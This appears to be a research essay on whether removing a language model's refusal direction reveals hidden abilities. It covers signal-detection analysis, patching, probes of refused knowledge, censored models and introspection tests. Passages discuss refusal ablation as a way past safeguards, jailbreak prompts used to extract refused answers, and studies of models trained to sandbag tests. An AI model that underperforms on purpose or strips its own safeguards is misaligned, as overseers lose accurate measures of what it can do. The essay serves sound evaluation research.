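In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory criticised physiologists who saw new activity after brain damage and inferred that the damaged area had been a suppressor. He compared studying the brain through lesions to studying a radio by removing its parts. If you take out a resistor, the radio may start to howl, but that doesn't show that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. It may have set the voltage of an amplifier that howls when the voltage is wrong.

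The argument applies to refusal ablation, but more strongly to some results than to others. Many different faults will make an amplifier howl, so we can infer little from the howl about what the radio could do before. But very few possible outputs are correct solutions to a hard mathematical problem, so a random fault is unlikely to produce one. If a model writes out such a solution after ablation, most of the mechanism that produced it must have been in the model already.

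A long, correct solution gives the release interpretation substantial support, but many claims about hidden abilities rest on much simpler outputs, such as more "yes" answers or a few more correct choices among four options. Damage could more easily produce those without releasing an ability. Even when the solution is long and correct, the edited model may have been the first to use the underlying machinery that way.

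### Lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders

Gregory's point is hard to check in a brain because nobody has the complete wiring diagram. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, checked it in a network small enough to analyze completely. The network had 19 units and 51 connections and played Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. Twelve input units, labeled with negative numbers, received a compressed version of the screen. Six output units, numbered from 0, represented the possible actions. The researchers produced the wiring with an algorithm that repeatedly mutated and recombined networks and kept the ones that scored well, rather than designing it themselves.

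The resulting network averaged 337 points, compared with about 1,650 for a person and 148 for random play. It played poorly but had clearly learned something. When it received noise instead of the screen, it scored 175.

They first silenced the units one at a time. Silencing input −1 or input −9 lowered the score sharply, and silencing most of the others made little difference. Silencing unit 4 or unit −5 *raised* the score. By the usual reasoning, those two units had been impairing the network's performance.

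Results for single connections didn't fit this account. The harm from losing input −1 came from losing its connection to unit 4, so the network apparently depended on the signal unit 4 received, even though it performed better without unit 4. The most damaging cut was to a connection from unit 0 to itself, yet silencing unit 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

Unit 0 turned out to stand for "no action". Input −4 pushed its activity up, and the loop from unit 0 to itself pushed it back down. Without the loop, unit 0 became so active that it beat the other actions, and the player stood still and got shot. Without input −4, unit 0 never became active enough to win, whether or not the loop was there. In simplified form:

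| Connections cut | What the network does |
|---|---|
| None | Plays |
| Input −4 to unit 0 | Plays |
| Loop on unit 0 | Freezes |
| Both | Plays |

This network can't learn or heal, yet it shows a Sprague effect, in which a second cut restores the performance that the first one ruined. Silencing unit 0 was harmless because it removed the input and the loop together.

Fakhar and Hilgetag assigned credit and blame using the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. It measures how much a part adds to the score, averaged over the combinations of other parts that might be present. In the simplified table, playing scores 1 and freezing scores 0. When the loop is intact, the score is 1 with or without the input, so the input contributes 0. When the loop is missing, adding the input lowers the score from 1 to 0, a contribution of −1. The input's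 Shapley value is the average of these, −½. The loop contributes 1 when the input is present and 0 when it is absent, so its value is +½.

The 51 connections allow more than two quadrillion combinations, so the researchers tested a sample of about 70,000 lesion combinations in all. Unit 0 ranked as the most important unit because of its loop. Unit −4 was the only unit with a large negative value, even though removing unit 4 or unit −5 had raised the score.

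Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased picture and combined lesions gave a more accurate one. The two methods may instead measure different things.

A single lesion measures the effect of silencing unit 4 in the intact network, and the score goes up. Input −4 has a negative value, but the table shows that removing it from the intact network has no effect. Its negative value comes entirely from networks that had already lost their loop. With either method, a higher score after a part is removed doesn't show that the part's function was to hold the score down.

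They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the activities of all the units. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more. However, the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values, so this agreement is not the independent support for the single-lesion ranking that it would normally appear to be. When researchers check an ablation result by measuring internal activity after the same ablation, the two measures can therefore agree and still miss the same contributions.

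A 19-unit network is very different from a language model, and the wiring behind the effect was clumsy, with a loop added to cancel a troublesome input that a better design would have dropped. But training doesn't guarantee tidy designs in large models either, and the counterweights Ahmad and colleagues found in chat models also oppose a signal the model itself produces. The researchers recommend using single lesions to test specific hypotheses, not to map functions onto parts. For refusal ablation, that means asking what else would have to be true if the gain came from releasing a hidden ability.

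### Telling the explanations apart

If a model scores higher on a test after ablation, the ablation may have released a hidden ability. At least four other explanations are possible, and each predicts something that researchers can check.

The model may just be readier to say "yes". The standard way to check this comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect a faint signal from how willing they are to report one. It uses the hit rate, the share of real signals to which the responder says "yes", and the false-alarm rate, the share of "yes" answers when there is no signal. Sensitivity is

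d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the area lies below the middle, and z(0.1) is −1.28. A responder who can't tell signal from no signal has equal rates of hits and false alarms, and so a d′ of 0.

Here are invented results for a model that has to say whether a text contains an error, when half of the texts do:

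| Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 |
| After, if only readier to say "yes" | 75% | 27% | 74% | 1.29 |
| After, if better at the task | 75% | 10% | 82.5% | 1.96 |

In the middle row, the model catches 50% more errors and its overall accuracy rises by four points, but it is no better at telling the two kinds of text apart. Its criterion has shifted, so it answers "yes" on less evidence. This raised accuracy because the original model answered "yes" too rarely for a test with equal numbers of each kind. Even when a test includes texts without errors, researchers need to report how often the model answers "yes" to each kind of text, not just the overall score.

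The formula assumes that the evidence for "yes" follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of text. It also can't give a usable value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Claims that ablation improves a model's ability to detect changes to its own activations depend heavily on this measure.

The score may also have risen because the test counted refusals as errors. For example, a model that refuses 30 of 100 four-option questions and gets 56 of the other 70 right scores 56%. If ablation makes it guess on those 30, it will get about 7 or 8 right, and its score will rise to around 63% without any new skill. If it answers them as well as the rest, it will get 24 right and score 80%.

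Scoring the 70 questions that the intact model never refused shows whether ablation changed performance where refusal played no part. If that score stays the same, the whole gain comes from the other 30 questions, and accuracy on those shows whether the ablated model is doing more than guessing. Researchers have to ask the intact model each question several times to sort them properly, because its refusals may be as inconsistent as those of the models at the Swiss court.

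A *newly opened pathway* is harder to detect, because it can yield correct answers with a higher d′ on questions that the model never refused. It helps to vary the size of the ablation. Instead of deleting the whole component along the refusal direction r, researchers can delete a fraction α of it:

x′ = x − α(x·r)r

In the earlier toy model, deleting 5/6.4, or about 78%, of the component along r moves an average refused request from 6.4 to 1.4, the level of an average answered one. If performance has already improved at that point, the gain doesn't depend on pushing the model to unusual values along r. If the gain appears only near full deletion or beyond, the model may be doing something it never does without intervention. This evidence is only suggestive, because a vector can have an ordinary value along one direction and still be an unusual combination overall, as in the dormant pathway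 described by Makelov and colleagues.

Random-direction controls test whether the gain depends on the refusal direction or whether any disturbance would produce it, much as the reversed current did for Chi and Snyder. The two disturbances must be about equally large, and simply deleting a random direction doesn't ensure that. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given vector, so deleting it removes a component less than 2% as long as the vector. If the component along the refusal direction is 20% as long as the vector, the control is more than ten times weaker than the ablation. If such a control produces no gain, that is only weak evidence that the refusal direction matters specifically.

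A fairer control changes the activation by the same amount in another direction. If u is a random direction of length one, researchers can use

x′ = x − (x·r)u

which moves x exactly as far as full ablation would. They can also delete a direction that carries ordinary information, such as the difference between a model's average activations on requests about cooking and requests about travel. This may be the better comparison, since models make little use of most random directions.

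The remaining explanation is *selection*. Anyone who ablates a model has to choose which examples define the direction, where to apply the edit and how much to delete. Suppose that 20 settings all leave a model's true accuracy at 50%, and that a researcher tests each on 100 questions. Chance alone makes each score vary by about 5 points, and if the variations are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. Reported alone, it looks like a gain of 9 points. (Using the same questions for every setting makes the scores less independent, which shrinks the illusion but doesn't remove it.)

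Researchers can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure carries less of this risk than most, because they didn't choose directions by how well the model did at some task. The risk is greater when researchers search for the setting that brings out the most of a supposed hidden ability.

None of these checks directly tests whether damage released a hidden ability. That requires evidence from the intact model, and the simplest way to get it is to bring out the ability without damaging the model. Researchers can reword the question, include worked examples, or ask many times and keep the attempts in which the model doesn't refuse. If an intact model refuses 19 times out of 20 but gives a correct and detailed answer on the other attempt, that answer shows it has the ability, and ablation isn't needed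 to prove it. If these methods fail, release is still possible, since refusal may be too strong for them to overcome, but the only evidence for it then comes from the ablated model.

| Explanation of the gain | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of an intact ability | Elicitation without ablation | The intact model sometimes succeeds with a better prompt or on repeated attempts |
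| Greater readiness to say "yes" | Hit and false-alarm rates, combined as d′ | Both rates rise and d′ stays about the same |
| Refusals scored as errors | Separate scores for questions the model never refused | There is no gain on those questions |
| Newly opened pathway | Graded doses and random-direction controls of equal size | The gain appears only outside the model's normal range, or after other disturbances too |
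| Selection of the best setting | Held-out questions | The gain shrinks or disappears on new questions |

In a single model, part of the gain may come from questions it could already answer but used to refuse, part from correct guesses on other questions it used to refuse, and a few points from a lucky choice of setting. The tests help separate these contributions, which is more useful than deciding whether there was a hidden ability.

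### When random noise raises a score

One entry in the table needs a qualification. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of models that they had instructed or trained to underperform on tests. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it raised the scores of many of these models considerably, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the ability.

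Random noise has no particular direction, so these gains would count as "other disturbances too" in the table. Yet the researchers knew the ability was hidden here, because they had arranged for the models to hide it. A gain from a random-direction control therefore shows that the effect isn't specific to the refusal direction, but it doesn't rule out release, because almost any disturbance may remove a fragile block.

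Later work suggests caution about treating any kind of performance gain as evidence of a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried a range of methods to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of ordinary models, which hadn't been trained to hide anything.

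## Does ablation show that a refusing model knew the answer?

The claim that a refusing model knew the answer is about the model's state while it was refusing. Researchers test this in several ways, and the results support claims of different strength. An answer is *decodable* if a classifier can recover it from the model's activations, *releasable* if some intervention makes the model give it, and *used* if the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it without any intervention.

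An answer can be decoded from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. In a tiny network built by Makelov and colleagues, the number x could be read from the first hidden unit, but that unit had no connection to the output. An intervention may also make a model give an answer that was absent during the refusal, either by supplying the answer or by leading the model to work it out for the first time.

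### Told to withhold the answer

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu and colleagues tested decoding and release on questions with two options, A and B. Each question had two versions, one ending with a request for exactly A or B and the other with an instruction to withhold the answer "for safety reasons" and output the word REFUSE. Their main model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave the right letter every time in the first version and refused every time in the second. So the intact model could already answer these questions.

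They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict the right letter from the model's activations just before it refused. On held-out questions, the probe recovered the full one bit of information in a choice between two equally likely letters. It did no better on tasks where the model gives its answer openly, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the model will give the answer that the probe predicts.

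The activations contained the answer, but not in the form that the output stage uses. In the refusing runs, the model scored the correct letter, A or B, higher only half of the time, which is chance.

The researchers tested release by patching. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from the answering run into the refusing run on the same question. When they patched a suitable layer, the model began its reply with the right letter every time, although half of the replies also contained a refusal phrase. Copying a single activation from the refusing run into the answering run never produced a refusal. The model still gave the right letter in up to half of the cases, depending on the layer, and in the rest it gave neither the right letter nor a refusal.

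Copying the last three tokens instead of one worked better. The model no longer gave any right answers, and it refused in 84% of cases. Adding a fourth token undid this completely, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

Liu and colleagues conclude that releasing an answer is a more local operation than restoring a refusal, a difference they call broken symmetry. The generated replies support this conclusion, though a single letter may simply be easier to produce than a refusal phrase. Their other main measure, which of the two letters the model favored, supports it less. After the reverse copy, the model favored the correct letter 50% of the time, which they count as a failure to restore suppression. But the untouched refusing run also scored 50%, so on this measure the copy made the answering run match the refusing one.

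It is also unclear why the two copies should mirror each other. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether that state is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the state it replaces was necessary. If a model holds an answer in several places, supplying it in one place may be enough to make the model give that answer, while overwriting it in one place leaves it intact in the others.

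A control suggests that refusal differs from other instructions. When the researchers told the Qwen model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, copying a single activation switched its behavior in both directions.

### What a copied activation brings with it

Copying has a more serious weakness as evidence of what the refusing model knew. The copied activation comes from a run in which the model was about to give the right letter, so the activation may contain that letter.

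Suppose two numbers describe a model's state. The first is positive if the model has settled on A and negative if it has settled on B, and the second measures refusal. The correct answer to some question is A, and in the run where the model answers, its state is (3, 0).

| State of the refusing model | Before the edit | After copying from the answering run | After removing the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
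| It has worked out the answer | (2, 6) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| It has not worked out the answer | (0, 6) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

Copying gives the right answer in both rows because the 3 comes from the other run, but removal gives it only in the first row, where the refusing model already had the answer.

In the real experiment, both runs contained the same question, so the output can't show which run supplied the letter. A better test would copy from an answering run on a different question whose answer is the other letter. The model should then answer its own question correctly if the copy only removes the refusal, but give the other question's letter if the copy carries an answer.

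Another control by Liu and colleagues hints that the copied activation carries the answer. They told the model to reply with C, PASS, NONE or SKIP, and copying a single activation again made it give the right letter in every case. Copying seems to work whatever the model was about to say, as we would expect if it replaces the planned output with another.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation and with control copies from unrelated states, partly because a copied state may not fit its new context. Here the probe provides some of the evidence that copying lacks, because it decoded the letter from the refusing run itself.

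### Removing a direction from seven models

Liu and colleagues also computed the difference between the refusing and answering states for 256 matched pairs of prompts, and removed the average difference from the refusing runs. An average over many questions should contain little information about whether A or B is right for a particular one, so a right answer after removal is better evidence that the refusing run contained the answer. However, the remaining layers still have access to the question and might work out the answer from it.

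These are the results at representative settings:

| Model | Refusals before → after | Right answers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Llama 8B | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Gemma 4, smaller version | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% → 0% | 0% → 50% |
| Qwen 14B | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 32B | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

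Four models went from getting every answer wrong to getting every answer right, which guessing can't explain. Mistral scored 50%, as expected from guessing between two letters, so that result alone is not evidence that it knew the answers.

The edit did nothing in the two larger Qwen models, even though the average difference described them about as well as it described the smaller ones. It accounted for at least 72% of the differences between refusing and answering states in the 14B model and at least 87% in the 32B model. So a direction can separate two kinds of state very well without giving any control over which one the model ends up in.

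The failure may be limited to the places the researchers edited. They edited only certain layers and tokens, whereas directional ablation removes a direction throughout the model. They also appear to have edited the 32B model only at depths that suited the 7B model. Copying whole activations at those depths also had no effect on the 32B model. Copying them deeper in the network did change the model's leaning towards the right letter, but it did not change the written reply in either of the larger models.

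All seven models could answer the questions when asked to, but ablating the refusal direction failed to reveal this knowledge in two of them. A model that still refuses after ablation may therefore know the answer.

### Refusals learned in training

The model in this experiment refused because it was instructed to, not because of safety training, and that probably made the answer easier to find. The instruction to withhold the answer came after the question and its options. In a model of this kind, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so everything the model had computed by the end of the options was identical in the two runs. The request itself triggers a learned refusal, which could change the processing from the first suspicious word.

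Liu and colleagues' checks on real harmful requests provide weaker evidence. The researchers asked for speeches, online threads and blog posts, and kept the 66 of 108 pairs in which the model reliably answered one version and refused the other. Copying an activation from the answering run into the refusing run produced a substantive reply in 59 to 64% of cases, but here too the copy may have brought content with it. A linear probe also identified which of ten categories of harm a refused request belonged to with 52% accuracy, against 10% by chance. This shows that the model represented the topic of the request, but not that it represented the answer.

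Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked in models' activations for information that the models have learned to refuse to give. They asked three chat models for numbers they usually decline to estimate, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation, and used jailbreak prompts to get answers. They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from a model's activations as it read a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the occupation. In the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the answers at around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The probes did worse on smaller models and on questions about politicians or invented people.

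Probes trained on a base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, sometimes worked on the chat version too. This suggests that training a model to refuse can leave its earlier associations in place. But "knowledge" is a strong word for them, since many of the questions have no reliable answer and the models may be repeating prejudices. The neutral sentence also contained no question, so the probes show what a model associates with an occupation but don't show that it computes an answer while refusing to give one.

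Shrivastava and Holtzman then asked whether the models use this information. They had the models compare up to 15,000 pairs of items, for example which of two occupations has more women, and turned the choices into a ranking. For two attributes of occupations, the ranking and the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7. This is consistent with a model using the same information for both tasks, but the correlation doesn't prove that it does, and the comparisons also needed prompts that circumvent refusal. A stronger test would change the decoded value inside the model and check whether its comparisons change accordingly.

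The best evidence that a model uses knowledge it withholds comes from models trained to censor. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked Qwen models about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally true ones. The researchers then showed an unedited model its own earlier replies as if another model had written them, and asked it to judge their accuracy. It distinguished truthful from untruthful replies nearly as well as an uncensored model did. It may have relied partly on the style of evasive replies, but it most likely used facts it normally withholds.

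Casademunt and colleagues also compared ways of getting the facts out of models. Ten ordinary replies per question from an 8-billion-parameter model contained 26% of the facts on their list. After the model was trained on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, its replies contained 73%. Those examples could not have taught the model the facts, so it must have had them already. No method eliminated false replies, and refusal ablation was not among the most reliable. The researchers had chosen questions that the models tended to answer falsely, and removing a refusal does not correct a false answer. They expect ablation would have done very well on questions the models always refuse.

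### A refusal can mean "I don't know"

A model sometimes declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where a model declines a request it may be able to fulfil, from abstention, where it has no sound basis for an answer. If ablating refusal also weakens abstention, the model may start answering questions it was right not to answer.

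Researchers disagree about how much the two kinds of refusal overlap. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of closely matched prompts. In each set, one request was unanswerable, for instance because it concerned something invented, another was answerable but improper, and two were ordinary requests on the same topic. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal, and in six models the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, which used prompts built differently, reports a similarity of only 0.19 in a small Qwen model, with each direction taken from the layer where it had the most effect.

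Even the smaller overlap affected the Qwen model's answers. In one example, the researchers asked it who plays a made-up character in a film. The intact model reasoned that it couldn't recall anyone of that name and gave an uncertain reply. When they subtracted the safety direction, the model described the character as a main one and named an actress who doesn't exist.

If the question had been about a real secret, readers could easily have mistaken that reply for knowledge that ablation had released. Researchers can guard against this mistake by mixing in questions about invented people and events. If an ablated model answers those just as confidently, it is making things up, and researchers need to check its other answers against the facts one by one.

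### When refusals count as wrong answers

As we saw in the previous section, ablation can look like a gain in ability if a test counts refusals as errors. If the test leaves refusals out instead, ablation can look like damage. Suppose that a model refuses 40 of 100 four-option questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its overall score is 45%, but it is right on 75% of the questions it answers. Neither figure measures what it knows about the 40 refused questions. Ablation might have any of these results, even if it changes nothing about the original 60:

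| On the 40 refused questions, the ablated model | Right answers there | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| is as accurate as on the others | 30 | 75% |
| guesses | 10 | 55% |
| is always wrong | 0 | 45% |

In the middle row, the overall score rises from 45% to 55% while accuracy on answered questions falls from 75% to 55%, though the model's ability hasn't changed. Reporting results separately for the 60 questions the model originally answered and the 40 it refused avoids both mistakes.

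The same problem affects probes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes to separate right answers from a group that combined wrong answers and refusals, so the probes could do well just by detecting refusals. A Llama model refused 63% of the questions on one test. When the researchers left out the refusals, the model's probe kept about 83% of its advantage, so most of what it had detected was correctness. For a Qwen model, they concluded that refusal better explained the probe's performance.

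Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, report a real case in which refusals had pushed scores to zero. They asked three Qwen coding models to add a specified, well-known security flaw to safe programs. The aim was to produce training data for tools that detect such flaws. The test used 20 longer and 50 shorter programs, three times each.

| Model | Programs | Refused before ablation | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
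|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B | Shorter | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7B | Longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B | Shorter | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14B | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B | Shorter | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Before ablation, the 14B model refused every request, so it produced no code to check and none of its output counted as valid. After ablation, at least 95% of its output was valid code. Carleo and colleagues say this is "not a capability gain" because the original model had refused everything, though it would look like one without the refusal data.

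The 7B model's results on longer programs are more informative because it sometimes complied before ablation, answering 16 of 60 requests and succeeding on 13 of those (81%). After ablation it succeeded on 54 of 60 (90%). Carleo and colleagues take this to mean that the edited model does what the original would have done if it had complied. The figures fit that reading, but 16 attempts is a small sample, and the requests the model accepted may not have been typical.

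Success rose sharply only where refusals had been common. The smallest model almost never refused, and ablation didn't help it. It sometimes copied the safe program unchanged and added a comment acknowledging the request, and sometimes changed the wrong part. These failures persisted after ablation, so they reflect a lack of skill. The researchers also accepted each edited model based on its refusals and general output, not its success at this task, so they weren't selecting for large gains.

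This pattern makes release the most plausible explanation for the larger models. But the original 14B model refused every time, so all the direct evidence for that model comes from the edited version. Having the original make harmless, similarly difficult changes to the same programs would be a simple way to check whether it already had the skill.

### When the test format removes the refusal first

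A model that rarely refuses questions on a test may still refuse to discuss the subject. The Llama model in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* almost never refused multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, even those it had refused in at least six of ten attempts when they were asked as open questions. It also chose the right option about as often on questions it had mostly refused as on questions it had never refused.

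To find out why, the researchers varied the prompt for questions that the model had mostly refused in open form but got right as multiple choice. The change came mostly from an instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than from the options. With just the question and options, the probability that the model's reply would open like a refusal was about 0.5. Describing the task as multiple choice made little consistent difference. Adding the instruction cut the refusal probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the right letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects.

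The activations changed too. For the open questions that the Llama model mostly refused, the component along the refusal direction was 11 to 12% as long as the whole activation vector. For the same questions in multiple-choice form it was under 4%, close to the 3% for harmless requests. Ablation therefore had little to remove in the multiple-choice test. (In a second model, from the Qwen family, the difference was in the same direction but much weaker, and the samples were small.)

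The researchers also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In the Llama model, the probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing in that model, although refusals stayed rare. In the Qwen model, disabling the top heads did not bring refusals back.

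The multiple-choice scores are better evidence of what a refusing model knows than an ablation would be, because they come from the intact model. But recognising the right option among four is easier than producing the answer without options. Grading the ablated model's replies to the open questions would show whether it can also produce the answer.

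## Does ablation show that a model can notice changes in its own activations?

After researchers removed its refusal direction, a Gemma model became about six times as likely to report that someone had tampered with its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the source of this result, takes it as a sign that the ability to notice such tampering is "underelicited". The task requires the model to answer a question about its own internal state rather than solve a problem or recall a fact, so even clear evidence that refusal had suppressed this ability would tell us little about whether refusal hides skill at mathematics.

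### Injecting a concept

Asking a model about its thoughts doesn't show whether it can introspect, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem with concept injection, which means putting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model about it.

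To get a vector for "bread", researchers record the model's activation at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activation at the end of similar requests about other words. Call the result v. Injection then replaces an activation x by

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength. The researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. Trials without an injection show how often the model gives a false alarm.

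Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, since adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. The yes-or-no answer is more informative because nothing about bread favours the word "yes". To answer correctly, the model needs some internal signal that its state doesn't fit the conversation. Lindsey also requires that the model could not have inferred the injection by reading its own output, so a reply that starts talking about bread and only then mentions an injected thought would fail. Ideally the report would also come from an internal representation of the state *as* a state, such as "a thought about bread", but Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for that.

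Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models Lindsey tested, noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Some older Claude models tended to decline the task, and versions of them trained to avoid refusals did better. This comparison did not use ablation, but it suggests that a habit of refusing can interfere with the test.

### Gemma with and without its refusal direction

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the suspicion that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states. The test used Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. A judge model read the replies and counted incoherent ones as failures to detect anything.

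| Gemma's reply | Intact | Refusal-ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |
| Reports an injection and names the right concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |

These figures come from injections at half the strength that works best in the intact model, because stronger injections make the ablated model incoherent. At the higher strength, intact Gemma reported 38% of injections, still without a false alarm. The intact model therefore shows the ability fairly often when the injection is strong enough, so the ability wasn't strictly hidden. Ablation changed how the model responds to weaker injections.

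How often the model reported an injection also varied widely by concept. At the higher strength, intact Gemma reported "garlic" every time and "silk" never. When the researchers injected "irony", it denied noticing anything and then remarked that it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke, so the injection had influenced the reply without leading to a report.

### Better at noticing, or readier to say so?

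Both hits and false alarms rose after ablation, so the model may only have become readier to say "yes". The measure d′ separates these possibilities. For the ablated model,

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.353 − (−1.454) ≈ 1.81

We can't calculate a usable d′ from the intact model's observed false-alarm rate of 0%, but the true rate is probably above zero, so we can try several small values.

| True false-alarm rate before ablation | d′ before | Change after ablation |
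|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.34 | +0.47 |
| 0.12% | about 1.8 | about none |
| 0.1% | 1.85 | −0.05 |

Whether ablation made the model better or worse at telling injections from controls depends on a difference of a few false alarms per thousand control trials. If the intact model gives one false alarm in every 200 control trials, ablation made it noticeably better, but if the intact model gives one in every 1,000, ablation made it slightly worse.

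To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many control trials the researchers ran. After n trials without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.12% takes about 2,500 clean trials. The paper's description of its trials includes the number of injections per concept (100) but not the number of controls. The control prompts also differ only in their trial number, from 1 to 10, so even a large number of control trials would only sample the same ten prompts repeatedly. Some trial numbers outside that range cause false reports even in the intact model, which reliably reported a thought about apples when the prompt said "Trial 30".

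*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, gives a rough independent estimate of the same Gemma model's false-alarm rate. It reports 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, or 0.3%. At that rate, d′ would have been about 1.5 before ablation, and ablation would have raised it modestly. This doesn't settle the matter, because the study used a different prompt that included an image, and three events are too few to fix the rate precisely. The true rate could be under 0.1% or close to 0.9%.

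The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is doubtful here. Gemma always notices some concepts and never notices others, so the curve for injections is probably wider. If it were 1.5 times as wide as the curve for control trials, and the intact model's false-alarm rate were about 0.006%, a change in readiness alone would explain the result. Distinguishing that rate from zero would take tens of thousands of control trials.

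For its comparison across several models, the paper subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. This difference can also rise without any improvement in detection. For Gemma it rises from 10.8 points to 56.5, but a model with a constant d′ of 1.81 would show almost exactly the same rise if it only became more likely to say "yes".

The naming results don't show that ablated Gemma notices more injections, because an injected concept can reach the output even when the model hasn't noticed it. Intact Gemma named the right concept in 43% of the injections it reported (4.6 out of 10.8), and ablated Gemma in 38% (24.1 out of 63.8), so the model named the concepts behind its additional reports nearly as well as the others. But when the researchers started intact Gemma's reply with a claim to detect a thought, the model named the right concept 58% of the time at the higher strength. Anything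 that makes Gemma say "yes" on injection trials will therefore produce correct names too.

If d′ was the same before and after ablation, the claim that the ability is underelicited would still hold. The intact model would distinguish injections from controls as well as the ablated one, but would say "yes" only in the clearest cases. Ablation would have made it report more of what it could already distinguish, without making it better at distinguishing. On a yes-or-no test of this kind, releasing the ability may mean only lowering the threshold for answering "yes".

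### What supports release

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers several further findings, and together they make it unlikely that the extra reports were a product of general damage.

The researchers repeated the experiment in five models, including Gemma, and also removed a random direction of matched size. Removing the random direction usually left the difference between hits and false alarms unchanged or reduced it. The gain therefore depends on the refusal direction, but this result doesn't show whether the direction affects sensitivity or readiness.

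They also tried to undo the habit of denial by training instead of ablation. They trained the same five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one reply in each pair. When the favoured replies said that the model had something that works like an internal state, detection of weak injections rose in all five models and false alarms stayed near zero. When the favoured replies claimed internal states outright, detection rose in four. Training the models to sound emotional raised detection but also caused many false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect. As the researchers had predicted, the important factor was whether the models had learned to deny inner states. A model trained to affirm inner states might say "yes" more readily to this question, but an indiscriminate shift towards "yes" would also raise false alarms,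 as it did in the emotional models, and the models trained to affirm inner states did not show that pattern.

The strongest evidence comes from a single trained vector, which the researchers added to Gemma's activations on every trial, whether or not they had also injected a concept. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model answer correctly. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 55, with no false alarms. Greater readiness to report an injection is a poor explanation, because it would also raise false alarms. If hits rose from 20% to 95% with d′ unchanged, for example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would rise to about 27%. And because the vector is the same on every trial, it carries no information about whether a concept was injected, so the rest of the model must supply that information.

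It's less clear that the intact model would use this information in the same way. With the vector in place, some of the features that contribute most to a "yes" are different. The researchers argue that the vector mainly amplifies existing mechanisms, because success still varies with injection depth in much the same way. They also find that the vector makes the model more inclined to answer assertively.

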